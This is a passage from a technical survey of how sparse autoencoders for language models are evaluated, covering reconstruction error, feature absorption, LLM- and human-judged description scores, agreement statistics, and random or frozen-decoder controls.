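A worse dictionary can get a better reconstruction score than a better one with the same size and L0. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) generated data from 50 known features, of which 11 were present on average, and trained an SAE with an L0 of 5. Its MSE was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for a dictionary with exactly the right directions and the same L0. The trained SAE had too few active latents to represent each feature present separately, so each latent also included small positive components of features that tend to occur with its main feature and small negative components of those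 that tend not to. They suggest that a latent for French poetry might similarly acquire a negative component for Harry Potter.

"Sparse but Wrong" argues that most sparse autoencoders in common use have too low an L0, meaning that too few features are active on each input. If that is right, the standard plots of reconstruction error against sparsity may favour dictionaries that mix features.

### What a good average can hide

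Good reconstruction shows that the dictionary loses only a small part of the activation, measured by squared length, on the data tested. The lost part may still include what someone is looking for.

Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first is 9.9 or −9.9 with equal probability. The second is 10 on the 1% of tokens that concern nerve agents and 0 on all others. Their variances are 98.01 and 0.99, so a dictionary that reproduces the first number exactly and always returns 0 for the second explains 99% of the total variance. But no probe on its reconstructions could detect which tokens concern nerve agents.

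On tokens that concern nerve agents, the dictionary loses about half of the activation's squared length. Such tokens are rare, so this has little effect on the average error. It may also have little effect on loss recovered. If the omission raises the loss by 1 on those tokens, the average loss rises by 0.01, and with the numbers used earlier the SAE still recovers 99.9% against zeroed activations. A researcher could measure the error on nerve-agent tokens alone, but would need to know in advance to check that concept.

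Deshpande (2026), in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, proves that reconstructions with the same squared error and the same L0 can preserve different linear probes. The proof uses ridge regression, a linear probe with a penalty on large weights. For any penalty strength, some activations have two such reconstructions, each of which preserves a probe that the other distorts.

The proof uses only two inputs, with activations $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. Reconstruction A changes the first to $(1.5, 0)$ and leaves the second alone. Reconstruction B leaves the first alone and changes the second to $(0, 1.5)$. Both have a total squared error of 0.25 and one active latent per input. A ridge probe fitted to detect the first input, with a penalty of 0.5, predicts 0.5 for that input from the original activations, 0.5 from B and 0.69 from A. A probe for the second input predicts 0.5 for that input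 from the original activations, 0.5 from A and 0.69 from B.

In this case both properties remain readable, and only the strength of the prediction changes. In a more extreme case, one reconstruction sets the first activation to zero and the other sets the second to zero. The errors and L0 are again equal, but each reconstruction erases a different property.

Deshpande's remedy is to train the SAE to preserve probe predictions as well as activations. Let $X$ hold the activations for $n$ tokens, one per row, and let $\lambda$ be the ridge penalty. The matrix

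$$K_X = X(X^\top X + n\lambda I)^{-1}X^\top$$

turns any list of target values into the predictions of the best ridge probe for them. The new loss compares this matrix with the one for the reconstructions, using a set of targets $Y$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\frac{\|X - \hat{X}\|_F^2}{\|X\|_F^2} + \gamma\,\frac{\|(K_X - K_{\hat{X}})Y\|_F^2}{\|K_X Y\|_F^2} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{sparse}}$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ are weights (this $\gamma$ is unrelated to shrinkage), and $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The targets can be random or represent a family of tasks that someone wants to protect.

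On one layer of GPT-2 small, with random targets, the new loss reduced the distortion of probe predictions by 10.6–11.4% in three pairs of training runs, without worsening reconstruction. About two thirds of the targets clearly did better, and about 9% clearly did worse. The new SAEs also did 0.9–2.4 percentage points worse when GPT-2 had to use their reconstructions to work out which of two people a sentence referred to. In a single pair of SAEs for another model, probes limited to five latents did not improve. Preserving what a new probe can learn from an activation is evidently different from preserving what the network already does with it, or from giving each concept its own latent.

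### Rotated solutions

The new loss keeps the squared-error term to penalize rotations of the activations. Rotating all the activations together would leave every ridge prediction unchanged, but the rest of the network could not use the result. Factor analysts have argued for decades about a similar freedom to rotate factors.

Suppose students' exam answers depend on two factors, verbal and mathematical ability. If $\mathbf{f}$ holds a student's two factor values and $W$ the weights that link them to the answers, then for any rotation $R$,

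$$W\mathbf{f} = (WR)(R^\top\mathbf{f})$$

The rotated factors might be overall ability and the difference between the two abilities, and they fit the answers exactly as well as the original ones. In 1956 Anderson and Rubin showed that if the factors follow normal distributions, this is true of every rotation, so we cannot tell from the fit which factors are real. Psychologists still chose among rotations. Thurstone looked for rotations with "simple structure", meaning many values near zero, and in 1958 Kaiser introduced varimax, which became the most popular way to find one.

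Rohe and Zeng (2020) defend this practice in *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference*. They prove that varimax can recover the original factors if these are independent and have heavier tails than a normal distribution. Any factor that is exactly zero more than five sixths of the time has heavy enough tails. *Optimal vintage factor analysis with deflation varimax* (2023) notes the long controversy over what varimax means and relies on the same two assumptions.

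The latents of an SAE are usually zero far more often than that, so sparsity does help settle the choice. The assumption that features are independent is less likely to hold. Take two features along the directions $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, each with strength 1 when present, and allow negative codes for simplicity. With the correct directions, the L1 penalty is 1 when one feature is present and 2 when both are. With directions rotated by 45 degrees, it is 1.41 either way. If both features are present in a share $q$ of the inputs that contain at least one, the average penalties are $1 + q$ for the correct directions and 1.41 for the rotated ones. The correct directions therefore have the lower penalty only if $q$ is below 41%. Above that, the rotated directions have the lower penalty and reconstruct the inputs just as well.

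Sparsity therefore picks out the right directions when features are rare and usually don't occur together. Rohe and Zeng's proof also covers only cases with fewer factors than measurements, but an SAE usually has many more latents than the activation has dimensions.

### Splitting and absorption

Many concepts form hierarchies, which violates the assumption that concepts occur independently. For example, every occurrence of the word "short" is also an occurrence of a word that starts with S.

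One common result is feature splitting, in which a single latent in a small dictionary becomes several narrower ones in a large dictionary. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found an SAE with one latent for tokens starting with "l" and another for tokens starting with "L". Splitting doesn't raise L0, because one latent is active either way, and the narrower directions may fit their own cases better. It is not always a fault, since both latents have clear meanings and some users may prefer two. But if "mathematics" is split into algebra, geometry and a dozen other topics, with no latent left for the general concept, the dictionary omits that concept even if the network uses it.

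Feature absorption does more damage. Here the general latent remains but has exceptions. Suppose 10% of tokens start with S, and a tenth of those are "short". In the readable solution, one latent represents "starts with S", another represents "short", and both are active on "short". Alternatively, the SAE can add the "starts with S" direction to the "short" latent and switch off the general latent for that word. Chanin and colleagues prove that the reconstruction stays perfect throughout this change, while the average sparsity penalty from the two latents falls:

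$$p_{11}(2 - \delta) + p_{10}$$

Here $p_{11}$ is the share of tokens with both features, $p_{10}$ is the share with only the general one, and $\delta$ is the degree of absorption, from 0 (none) to 1 (full). In the example, the penalty falls from 0.11 to 0.10.

This proof lets the "short" latent's decoder direction grow longer, but most SAEs fix that length. *C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the same incentive exists with fixed-length directions, where absorption lowers the penalty on "short" from 2 to 1.41. A TopK SAE has no penalty, but absorption reduces the number of active latents on that word from two to one, which frees a place for another latent.

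Chanin and colleagues traced a real case in the model Gemma-2-2B. One latent seemed to detect tokens that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81 (F1 combines the share of detections that are right with the share of cases found). But it was inactive on "short", where a latent specific to that word was active instead. Ablating the specific latent had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to give the word's first letter. When they first removed the "starts with S" component from that latent, ablating it no longer had a significant effect. The model was therefore using the "starts with S" information even though the latent that seemed to represent it was inactive.

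They found absorption in every SAE they tested, and more in wider and sparser ones. The "female words" latent that was inactive on "Lily" follows the same pattern of absorption.

Some newer designs reduce the problem, but reconstruction scores are a poor guide to which ones. In Karvonen and colleagues' tests, Matryoshka SAEs did best on absorption although they reconstructed slightly worse than TopK and BatchTopK SAEs. Jin and colleagues penalize pairs of latents with similar decoder directions, using the latents' activity over a whole batch of inputs. This reduced both splitting and absorption in a BatchTopK SAE without harming reconstruction, so reconstruction scores alone would not have revealed the improvement. Their mathematical guarantee requires a condition that held in 88.1% of the absorption pairs they checked.

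### What the dictionary leaves out

Reconstruction is still worth measuring. It takes little compute, is stable and needs no labels. When Karvonen and colleagues test SAEs with labelled concepts, they examine only a fraction of each SAE's latents, whereas reconstruction involves every latent that is active on the data. They call the curve of fidelity against sparsity "necessary but not sufficient" for judging an SAE.

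A small reconstruction error also limits how much an explanation can have missed. An activation is the sum of its reconstruction and an error, and an explanation built only from latents omits the error. The increase in loss measures how much that omission matters, on average, for the network's predictions on the test data. For linear probes, Deshpande proves that the distortion of ridge predictions is at most a constant times the squared error, where the constant depends on the size of the activations and the strength of the penalty. A small enough error therefore keeps the distortion small for every such probe, including probes for concepts nobody has thought of. The nerve-agent example is consistent with this, because its error of 1% was still too large.

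A poor reconstruction score is strong evidence against the claim that a dictionary describes a whole layer, but much weaker evidence against a single latent. A latent may represent French well even if the dictionary misses much else in the layer.

A larger dictionary can reduce an SAE's error by learning more features, but part of the error seems to remain. Engels and colleagues tested this by fitting a linear map to predict the SAE's error from the activation. The map explained between 15% and 72% of the error's variance, depending on the SAE. They think this predictable part includes features the dictionary has not yet learned. In the middle layers they studied, the unpredictable part stayed roughly constant as dictionaries grew at a fixed L0. A new SAE trained on the unpredictable part reconstructed its input less well, and had less interpretable latents, than one trained on the predictable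 part. Both parts raised the network's loss in proportion to their size, so the unpredictable part is not just harmless noise.

Reconstruction error affects how researchers study single latents. Chanin and colleagues, for example, add the error back to the reconstruction before they ablate anything, so that inserting the SAE does not itself change the model's output. This is a sensible way to isolate one latent's effect. But the model can still use everything in the error, so an account of its behaviour that lists only latents is incomplete, even if every label is right.

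## Scoring feature descriptions with people and language models

To test a label, researchers use it to predict where the latent will be active in new text, then check the prediction. People can do this for a few dozen latents, but for dictionaries with millions, language models usually write and check the labels.

### From activating passages to a score

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) describe a typical procedure in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They run a network and its SAE over 10 million tokens and record where each latent is active. For each latent, a language model called the explainer reads 40 passages of 32 tokens, with the active tokens marked, and writes a short description, such as one that begins "Prepositions and verbs denoting directional movement or change". Another model, the judge, then uses the description to predict where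 the latent is active in other passages. The judge isn't given the latent's values on these passages, so it should do well only if the description is informative.

Researchers have several ways to turn the judge's answers into a score.

- *Simulation:* the judge predicts the latent's value at every token, and the score is the correlation between predicted and actual values.
- *Detection:* the judge reads unmarked passages and decides, for each one, whether the latent is active anywhere in it.
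- *Fuzzing:* the judge reads passages with some tokens marked and decides whether the marked tokens fit the description. Where the latent is active, the marks show the active tokens. In the other passages, they are on arbitrary tokens.
- *Purity:* the judge decides which passages contain the described property, and the score is high if the latent is most active on those passages.

If $a_t$ is the latent's actual value at token $t$ and $\hat{a}_t$ the judge's prediction, the simulation score is

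$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})(\hat{a}_t - \bar{\hat{a}})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (\hat{a}_t - \bar{\hat{a}})^2}}$$

Purity comes from Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, who compute it as average precision. Rank the passages from the highest activation to the lowest. Let $P_j$ be the share of the top $j$ passages that contain the property, and $R_j$ the share of all passages with the property that are in the top $j$. Then

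$$\text{AP} = \sum_j (R_j - R_{j-1})\,P_j$$

If there are four passages and the first, second and fourth contain the property, the score is (1 + 1 + 3/4)/3, or 0.92.

A detection score is easy to work out by hand. Jin and colleagues give a sample test for a latent that supposedly responds to words for round or circular shapes. The judge gets fifteen passages, including one that mentions a circular bezel, one that mentions two big round holes, and one that mentions the eleventh round of a racing series. Suppose the latent is active on five of the fifteen, and the judge picks four of those plus the racing passage.

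| | Judge predicts active | Judge predicts inactive |
|---|---|---|
| Latent active | 4 | 1 |
| Latent inactive | 1 | 9 |

The judge is right on 13 of 15 passages, or 87%. But a judge that always answered "inactive" would be right on 10, or 67%. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the success rates on active and inactive passages. The judge's balanced accuracy is (4/5 + 9/10)/2 = 0.85, while a judge that always gave the same answer would score 0.5.

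Paulo and colleagues recommend using more than one score. A description can do well on fuzzing but worse on detection if it identifies the right words but not the contexts in which the latent responds to them. Detection and fuzzing each cost at most a fifth as much as simulation.

### Choosing what to test

A description's score depends heavily on which passages the explainer and the judge see. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) report in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* that such choices affect scores more than the SAE's design does.

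Many researchers have shown the explainer only the passages that activate a latent most strongly. Paulo and colleagues found that this gives short, specific descriptions that fail on weaker activations. Passages from the whole range of activations give descriptions that cover more cases but are sometimes too broad to be informative. Suppose a latent responds strongly to French recipes and weakly to all other French text. The description "French recipes" would look perfect in a test that used only the strongest activations, but a test that included weaker ones would show that it is too narrow.

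Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, test descriptions across the whole activation range by having the judge rank three passages with low, medium and high activation. They tried this on 80 artificial latents, comparing each correct description with one that swapped high and medium activation. The correct description scored higher on the ranking test for all 80 latents. On tests where the judge only decided whether the latent was active, it scored higher for at most 22, because both descriptions lead to the same answer.

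The score also depends on which inactive passages the judge sees. Zhang and Wang imagine a latent that is active on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, which together account for about 0.01% of tokens. A random sample would probably contain neither, so the description "Socrates" would score perfectly as long as the judge always answered "inactive". Adding passages where the latent is active would show that the description leaves out Los Angeles. But a French latent labelled "foreign languages" would still score well unless the inactive passages included near misses, such as Spanish text.

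The number of marked tokens in a passage can also reveal whether the passage is active. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined fuzzing results for 500 latents on Neuronpedia, an online library of latents and their descriptions. In active passages, the software marks only tokens with at least 30% of the passage's highest activation, an average of 1.9 tokens. The number of marks in inactive passages instead depends on how many tokens are active at all, however weakly, and averages 3.6. Every inactive passage in a test has the same number of marks, so someone who knows that number can nearly always identify the inactive passages by counting marks. This rule has a balanced accuracy of 0.969 without using the description or the text, compared with 0.838 for the language models that served as judges.

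Chen found no sign that the judges used the number of marks as a clue, and removing the clue did not change the score of the judge tested. In a separate simulation test on 49 latents, with passages cut at random points, predicted and actual activations correlated at 0.331 when the judge had the correct description and at 0.013 when it had one shuffled in from elsewhere. So the descriptions carry information, but a fuzzing score of 0.838 is weak evidence of it. Chen recommends that papers report each score next to the best score possible without the description.

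A latent can also be described by its effect on the network's output instead of by the inputs that activate it. Paulo and colleagues found a latent that makes the network produce words related to reputation but has no simple description in terms of inputs. Its detection score was 0.6, which would normally suggest it was hard to interpret.

Conversely, latents that respond to different inputs can have similar effects on the output. Zhang and Wang describe two latents from one SAE, one active on "the" and the other on possessives such as "whose". Labels based on inputs would make them look like different features, but their decoder directions are similar, and adding either direction usually made the network more likely to produce the same test word, "aim".

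### Studies with human raters

Researchers asked people to judge the dimensions of word vectors long before SAEs. In a word intrusion test, a person sees several words that score highly on a dimension, plus one that doesn't, and tries to spot the odd one out. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) review these studies in *From superposition to sparse codes*. In a 2012 study, people found the odd word 46% of the time with ordinary vectors and 92% with sparse ones. In a 2015 study, the success rate rose only from 57% to 71%, and agreement between raters rose from 70% to 77%.

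In vision research, people often see two images and choose the one that strongly activates a given unit. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) used a related test to check an automatic score. Three people compared the 16 images that most activated one unit with the 16 for another, and voted on which set contained images that looked more alike. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) avoid new ratings by matching latents to concepts that people have already marked in images. They check the matches on pairs of images that differ in only one attribute.

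For language models, Bricken and colleagues had a team member rate neurons and latents without knowing which were which, and the latents scored much higher. Later studies used more varied tasks. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) adapted word intrusion by showing four passages that activate a latent and one that doesn't. In *SAEExplainer* (2026), people read a description and chose which of two passages with similar meanings activated the latent. Jin and colleagues had people do the work of both models, writing a description from one set of passages and making predictions about another. In *From Input to Output* (2026), people rated descriptions of what activates a latent and what the latent does to the output, and labelled the relation between the two as "equivalent", "shift" or "break".

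| Study | Raters | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | The authors | 56 latents | 65% correct, and 78% on the strongest activations (chance: 20%) |
| *SAEExplainer* | 3 | 50 latents each | 87% correct with the best descriptions (chance: 50%) |
| Jin and colleagues | 3 | 30 latents, 450 predictions each | 97.3% match with a model judge |
| *From Input to Output* | 2 | 40 latents | 70.0% agreement on the relation labels |

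These studies are small, and Paulo and Belrose were rating latents from their own SAEs, but the results give some support for using models in place of people. Across the 56 latents, a model's accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.85 with theirs. On a smaller set of 40, two people correlated at 0.87 with each other, while the model correlated at 0.86 with one of them and only 0.69 with the other.

Agreement was lower when people rated descriptions. Paulo and colleagues collected ratings of how well 81 descriptions fitted a total of 700 passages. The rank correlation with these ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. These correlations are high enough to separate very good descriptions from very bad ones, but a small difference between two latents' scores may not match people's ratings.

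### Agreement beyond chance

The 97.3% match that Jin and colleagues report sounds almost perfect. But a latent is inactive on most text, so two judges who say "no" nearly every time will usually agree even if neither has understood the description. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 0 if two judges agree only as often as they would by chance, and 1 if they always agree.

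If the correct answer is "no" for 95% of the passages, two judges who each said "no" to a random 95% of them would agree 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of the time. With observed agreement of 97.3%, kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be (0.973 − 0.905)/(1 − 0.905), or about 0.72. This is still good agreement, but less impressive than the raw 97.3%.

The 95% is an assumption. In the sample test about round shapes, roughly a third of the passages fit the description. If a third of all answers were "yes", chance agreement would be 56% and kappa would be 0.94. Readers therefore need to know how often each judge said "yes".

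*From Input to Output* reports much lower agreement, at 70.0%, but there were three labels to choose from, and the reported kappa of 0.576 implies chance agreement of only about 29%. The study also compared people's verdicts on whether an interpretation was plausible with an automatic score. The two agreed in 38 of 40 cases for one rater and 37 for the other, but much of that agreement could be due to chance if nearly all the interpretations passed.

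Jin and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.74 between people's scores and the model's. This measures whether they agree on which latents are easier to predict, not how often their predictions match. One person matched 96.7% of the model's predictions but had a correlation of only 0.63, while another matched 97.6% and had a correlation of 0.86. The model's average score was about 0.92 for both kinds of SAE in the study, so most latents were probably near the top of the scale, where a few mistakes can change their order.

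### Labels that pass and still mislead

Some labels have the wrong scope. Puri and colleagues found a unit that responds to the expression "under someone's belt" but was described as "belt". New sentences that a model wrote from this description did not reliably activate the unit. Another unit responded to "each" but also to many unrelated words, so a label that mentioned only "each" was too narrow. A high simulation score does not rule out such problems. In a sample of neurons from Llama 3.1 8B, the 10% with the highest simulation scores had lower average purity than the sample as a whole.

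A label can also describe a latent accurately without distinguishing it from others. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) examined labels that experts had written for 722 latents from two language models. The experts used only 235 different labels, and 82.1% of the latents shared a label with at least one other. The label "plural nouns" covered 101 latents. On average, knowing the label still left about seven equally likely latents.

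Some of this repetition is harmless. The 101 "plural nouns" latents come from 18 different places in the two models, and a network may well represent the same property at several layers. Two latents in the same dictionary with the same label are a bigger problem, because if someone says that the network uses "the plural nouns latent" to choose a verb, nobody can tell which one they mean. Some experts also added details that their short labels leave out, such as that a latent was active mainly in algebra or in scientific writing.

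McCann proposes a test for this problem. It pairs each latent with others that are active on much the same text. A judge sees one passage that activates only the first latent and one that activates only its neighbour, and tries to tell them apart using the first latent's description. If the description fits both latents equally well, the judge will be right about half the time.

It is harder to notice when a latent is active only on text that fits its label but is inactive on much of that text. Suppose 1% of passages are in French and a "French" latent is active on half of them. In a detection test with 100 active passages and 100 random inactive ones, an average of about 0.5 of the inactive passages would be in French. A judge that recognised French perfectly would have a balanced accuracy of 99.7%, even though the latent misses half of all French passages.

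Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measure how often a latent activates on text similar to its known examples. They give a language model 15 passages that activate the latent, ask for ten similar ones, and count how many of the new passages activate it. They don't use a description of the latent, so a bad description cannot cause a low score. In a sparse autoencoder with a million latents, they tested 1,347 latents with automated interpretability scores of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 activated on at most half of the new passages, and 23 on at most a fifth.

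A low score could mean that the new passages were poor imitations. To check, Tian and colleagues mixed 62 passages that had failed to activate a latent with 40 control passages, and asked people to compare each one with real examples without knowing its source. People called 79% of the failed passages indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% of passages that did activate the latent. The failures therefore seem to be due mostly to the latents.

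About 6% of the well-labelled latents were inactive on at least half of the matching passages. That would be a serious fault in an otherwise convincing latent used in the alarm for harmful requests. The true share may be higher, because Tian and colleagues excluded rare latents and those that stopped responding to shortened passages, which left only about a fifth of their sample. Absorption, which made the "starts with S" latent inactive on "short", is one known cause of low sensitivity. Sensitivity also fell on average as dictionaries got larger.

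Averages across a dictionary can hide a further problem, because they usually count every latent equally. Zhang and Wang measured each latent's dominance, meaning its average share of the total latent activation on an input:

$$\rho_i(\mathbf{x}) = \frac{|f_i(\mathbf{x})|}{\sum_j |f_j(\mathbf{x})|}$$

They evaluated more than 600 SAEs with their ranking test, in which random guessing would succeed 16.7% of the time. Judges ordered the passages correctly 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of latents and 64.1% for the rest. This small gap varies between designs. It was 5.9 percentage points for BatchTopK SAEs and slightly reversed for JumpReLU SAEs. Dominant latents are also not necessarily important, since a latent with large values may have little effect on the output. Still, an unweighted average will slightly overstate how well a dictionary's latents can be described if the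 most active ones are the hardest to describe.

### Human-readable units and the network's own

A high score supports the claim that a description predicts where a latent is active on text like the test passages, but it does not show that the network uses the property described. Chen also cites findings that SAEs with random directions can score close to trained ones.

A more basic worry is that the properties people can name may not be the units the network uses. Learning to predict text does not require a network to divide the world up as people do. If researchers keep the dictionaries that are easiest to label, they may be selecting for resemblance to human concepts. Klindt and colleagues use interpretability as a stand-in for recovering the true features. This works only if the true features are interpretable, which they treat as an additional assumption.

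Paulo and Belrose describe an attempt to replace latents' real values with values that a model predicted from the latents' descriptions, and then let the network continue running. If the descriptions captured what the network needed, its performance should have hardly changed. The results were mostly negative, which shows that the descriptions lost something important. But the descriptions may have been too crude, for example about how active a latent should be.

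The usual reply is that explanations are for people. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017) lists tests in which real people do simplified tasks as one way to evaluate explanations. Zhang and Wang argue that an explanation can be faithful to a network's computation and still be useless if nobody can interpret its units. Suppose someone traces a model's answer about whether Socrates is mortal back to the word "Socrates". That may be correct, but it doesn't show whether the model was responding to the name, its position in the sentence or its role in the argument.

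This is a good reason to want readable units, but it doesn't make any particular set accurate. A metro map can distort distances to help passengers, but it shouldn't show a line that doesn't exist. Similarly, a label can simplify what a latent does, but anyone who uses it to explain the network's behaviour still has to show that the network uses the property it describes.

Paulo and Belrose suggest a looser standard, under which a latent is interpretable if a person can tell passages where it is active from passages where it is inactive, even if they can't say how. This covers properties that have no name, but not properties that nobody can recognise. A latent that represented an unrecognisable property would score badly, and so would one that mixed several ordinary properties. Either could explain the lower scores of dominant latents, and no test based on human or model agreement can distinguish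 the two.

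## Controls: random dictionaries, untrained models and known answers

If students average 90% on an exam after taking a course, and other students average 87% without taking it, the exam is poor evidence that the course taught anything. The course may still have taught a lot, since the exam may have been too easy or covered only what everyone already knew.

Scores for dictionaries need the same comparison. If a dictionary without learned features scores 0.87, a trained dictionary's score of 0.90 does not by itself show that training found any features. Researchers build such controls by replacing either part of the SAE or the weights of the network that produces the activations with random numbers. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that these two kinds of control test different conclusions.

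| Control | What training could not supply | What a high score then fails to show |
|---|---|---|
| SAE with random decoder directions | The latents' directions | That the SAE found the network's feature directions |
| SAE with random encoder weights | The kind of input that activates each latent | That the SAE learned when a feature is present |
| Ordinary SAE on a network with random weights | Anything the network would have learned | That the network learned the features |

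Researchers can also generate the activations themselves. They then know the true features and can look for them in the dictionary directly.

### Data with known features

Early tests of this kind, such as Conjecture's in 2022, were encouraging, but they typically used only about twice as many features as dimensions. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used 32 times as many, with 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions. They made each sample from about 20 of these directions. Each SAE had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, matching the number of true features and roughly how many were active in each sample. For every true feature, they found the latent with the closest decoder direction. A cosine above 0.8 counts as a match here.

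When all the features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features, with BatchTopK matching 3 out of 3,200.

In a more realistic setting, the most common features appeared in about one sample in 16 and the rarest in about one in 300,000. All four designs reconstructed about equally well, each explaining about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three only 7–9%.

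The percentages are low partly because they count every feature equally. The SAEs mainly recovered the most common features. With these frequencies, the most common 9% of features account for about 59% of all occurrences, and the most common 43% account for nearly 99%. As in the nerve-agent example, missing the rare features reduces explained variance only slightly. But rarity cannot explain the failures in the first setting, where all features were equally common.

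Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built a larger test, *SynthSAEBench*, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Many of the features form hierarchies, in which "golden retriever" can be present only if "dog" is, and some tend to occur together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave the SAEs only 4,096 latents because they expect language models to have more features than any SAE has latents. They used each latent as a detector for the true feature closest to it. The best design, Matryoshka, reached an average F1 of about 0.88. Probes trained with labels on the same activations averaged 0.97 for the 4,096 most common features, so the activations contained information that the latents did not isolate as well.

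Matching pursuit SAEs gave the best reconstructions but were poor at recovering features. They choose latents one at a time, each time taking the one that best fits the part of the activation not yet reconstructed. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the features into fewer dimensions, increasing the interference between them, these SAEs explained more of the variance but recovered the features less well.

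### From synthetic data to language models

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe their benchmark as a lower-bound test. If an SAE design fails when every feature is a single direction, it is unlikely to work on a language model, where some features may not be single directions. In their benchmark, as in language models, Matryoshka SAEs reconstruct worse but have better latents, BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs perform almost equally, and ordinary probes beat single latents.

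This is a reasonable argument, but synthetic data can also be harder than real data. Korznikov and colleagues put 20 features into 100 dimensions, whereas their main SAEs for the model Gemma-2-2B used 160 latents for 2,304 dimensions. Nobody knows how many features a language model has or how strongly they are correlated, so nobody knows how to set those numbers in a simulation, as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge.

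Rankings of designs do not carry over reliably even between synthetic tests. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found Matryoshka SAEs best at recovering features. When Korznikov and colleagues trained their own SAEs on the same benchmark, Matryoshka came last of four designs and TopK came first. The two teams used different sparsity levels and scored recovery differently. One averaged over matched pairs of latents and features, the other over all the true features, including those a small dictionary has no room for. But Lamsiyah and colleagues cite an experiment with 128 features in which TopK's recovery fell from 98.4% to 23.4% when $k$ rose from 20 to 50.

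These experiments provide several counterexamples to the claim that good reconstruction guarantees recovery, and one would be enough to refute it. The rankings are less certain, and the experiments do not support any estimate of the share of a language model's features that SAEs recover.

### SAEs with frozen parts

For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues trained ordinary SAEs alongside three restricted versions:

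- **Frozen decoder.** Each latent keeps a random direction, and only the encoder learns.
- **Soft-frozen decoder.** Each direction can move, but must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.
- **Frozen encoder.** The encoder weights stay random. Training adjusts only the decoder and the thresholds for activity.

They used four measures. The first two are explained variance and an automated interpretability score. The third, probing, measures how accurately the single best latent for a concept, such as a profession or a language, detects that concept. For the fourth, causal editing, they take a model's activation for "Paris", learn which latent values to copy over from "Tokyo", and check whether the model now places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there. The score averages success at changing the target fact and success at leaving the others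 unchanged.

On each measure, the best restricted SAE came close to the fully trained one. It scored 0.79 against 0.85 on explained variance, 0.87 against 0.90 on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing.

However, those four scores come from different restricted SAEs, and no single one achieves them all. The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Each direction has length 1, and the second column gives the length of the part that training could set freely.

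| SAE | Free part | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 1 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen, cosine at least 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Soft-frozen, cosine at least 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Soft-frozen, cosine at least 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Frozen decoder, any direction equally likely | 0 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Frozen decoder, directions spread like the activations | 0 | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
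| Frozen encoder | 1 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The SAE that scored 0.69 on probing explains far less variance than the trained one and is much worse at editing. Its directions are also partly informed by data, since Korznikov and colleagues sampled them to follow the spread of real activations.

The trained SAEs were also usually better. Across layers, models and designs, they had significantly higher explained variance in all 30 comparisons, higher probing accuracy in 21 and higher editing scores in 20. Each comparison used only three training runs, so a non-significant difference is weak evidence that two SAEs are equal.

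Some of the tests leave little room for a trained SAE to do better. An edit that changes nothing fails the first half of the editing test and passes the second, so it should score about 0.5. In one configuration on Llama-3-8B, a frozen SAE explained no variance and its probing accuracy was exactly at chance, but it still scored 0.485 on editing, compared with 0.527 for the trained SAE. The scores on that model were similar mainly because almost no edits worked. At layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the trained SAE scored 0.72 and the frozen decoders stayed close to 0.5, so the test did separate learned directions from random ones.

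The interpretability test was an easy one too, because its inactive passages were random and so included few near misses.

Interpretability and probing scores depend only on when latents are active and how strongly, which the encoder determines. An SAE with a frozen or soft-frozen decoder still has a fully trained encoder, so its good scores on these measures are not surprising. They show that neither score is evidence about the decoder's directions, which researchers use for steering. The SAE with a frozen encoder is a better control for testing whether the scores reflect learning at all, and it did worse. Only about 30% of its latents had interpretability scores above 0.7, while the trained SAE averaged 0.90.

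### How random is a soft-frozen decoder?

The closest match to the trained SAE was the soft-frozen decoder, so much depends on how random it really is. If $\mathbf{d}_0$ is a latent's starting direction, training can turn it into

$$\mathbf{d} = 0.8\,\mathbf{d}_0 + 0.6\,\mathbf{u}$$

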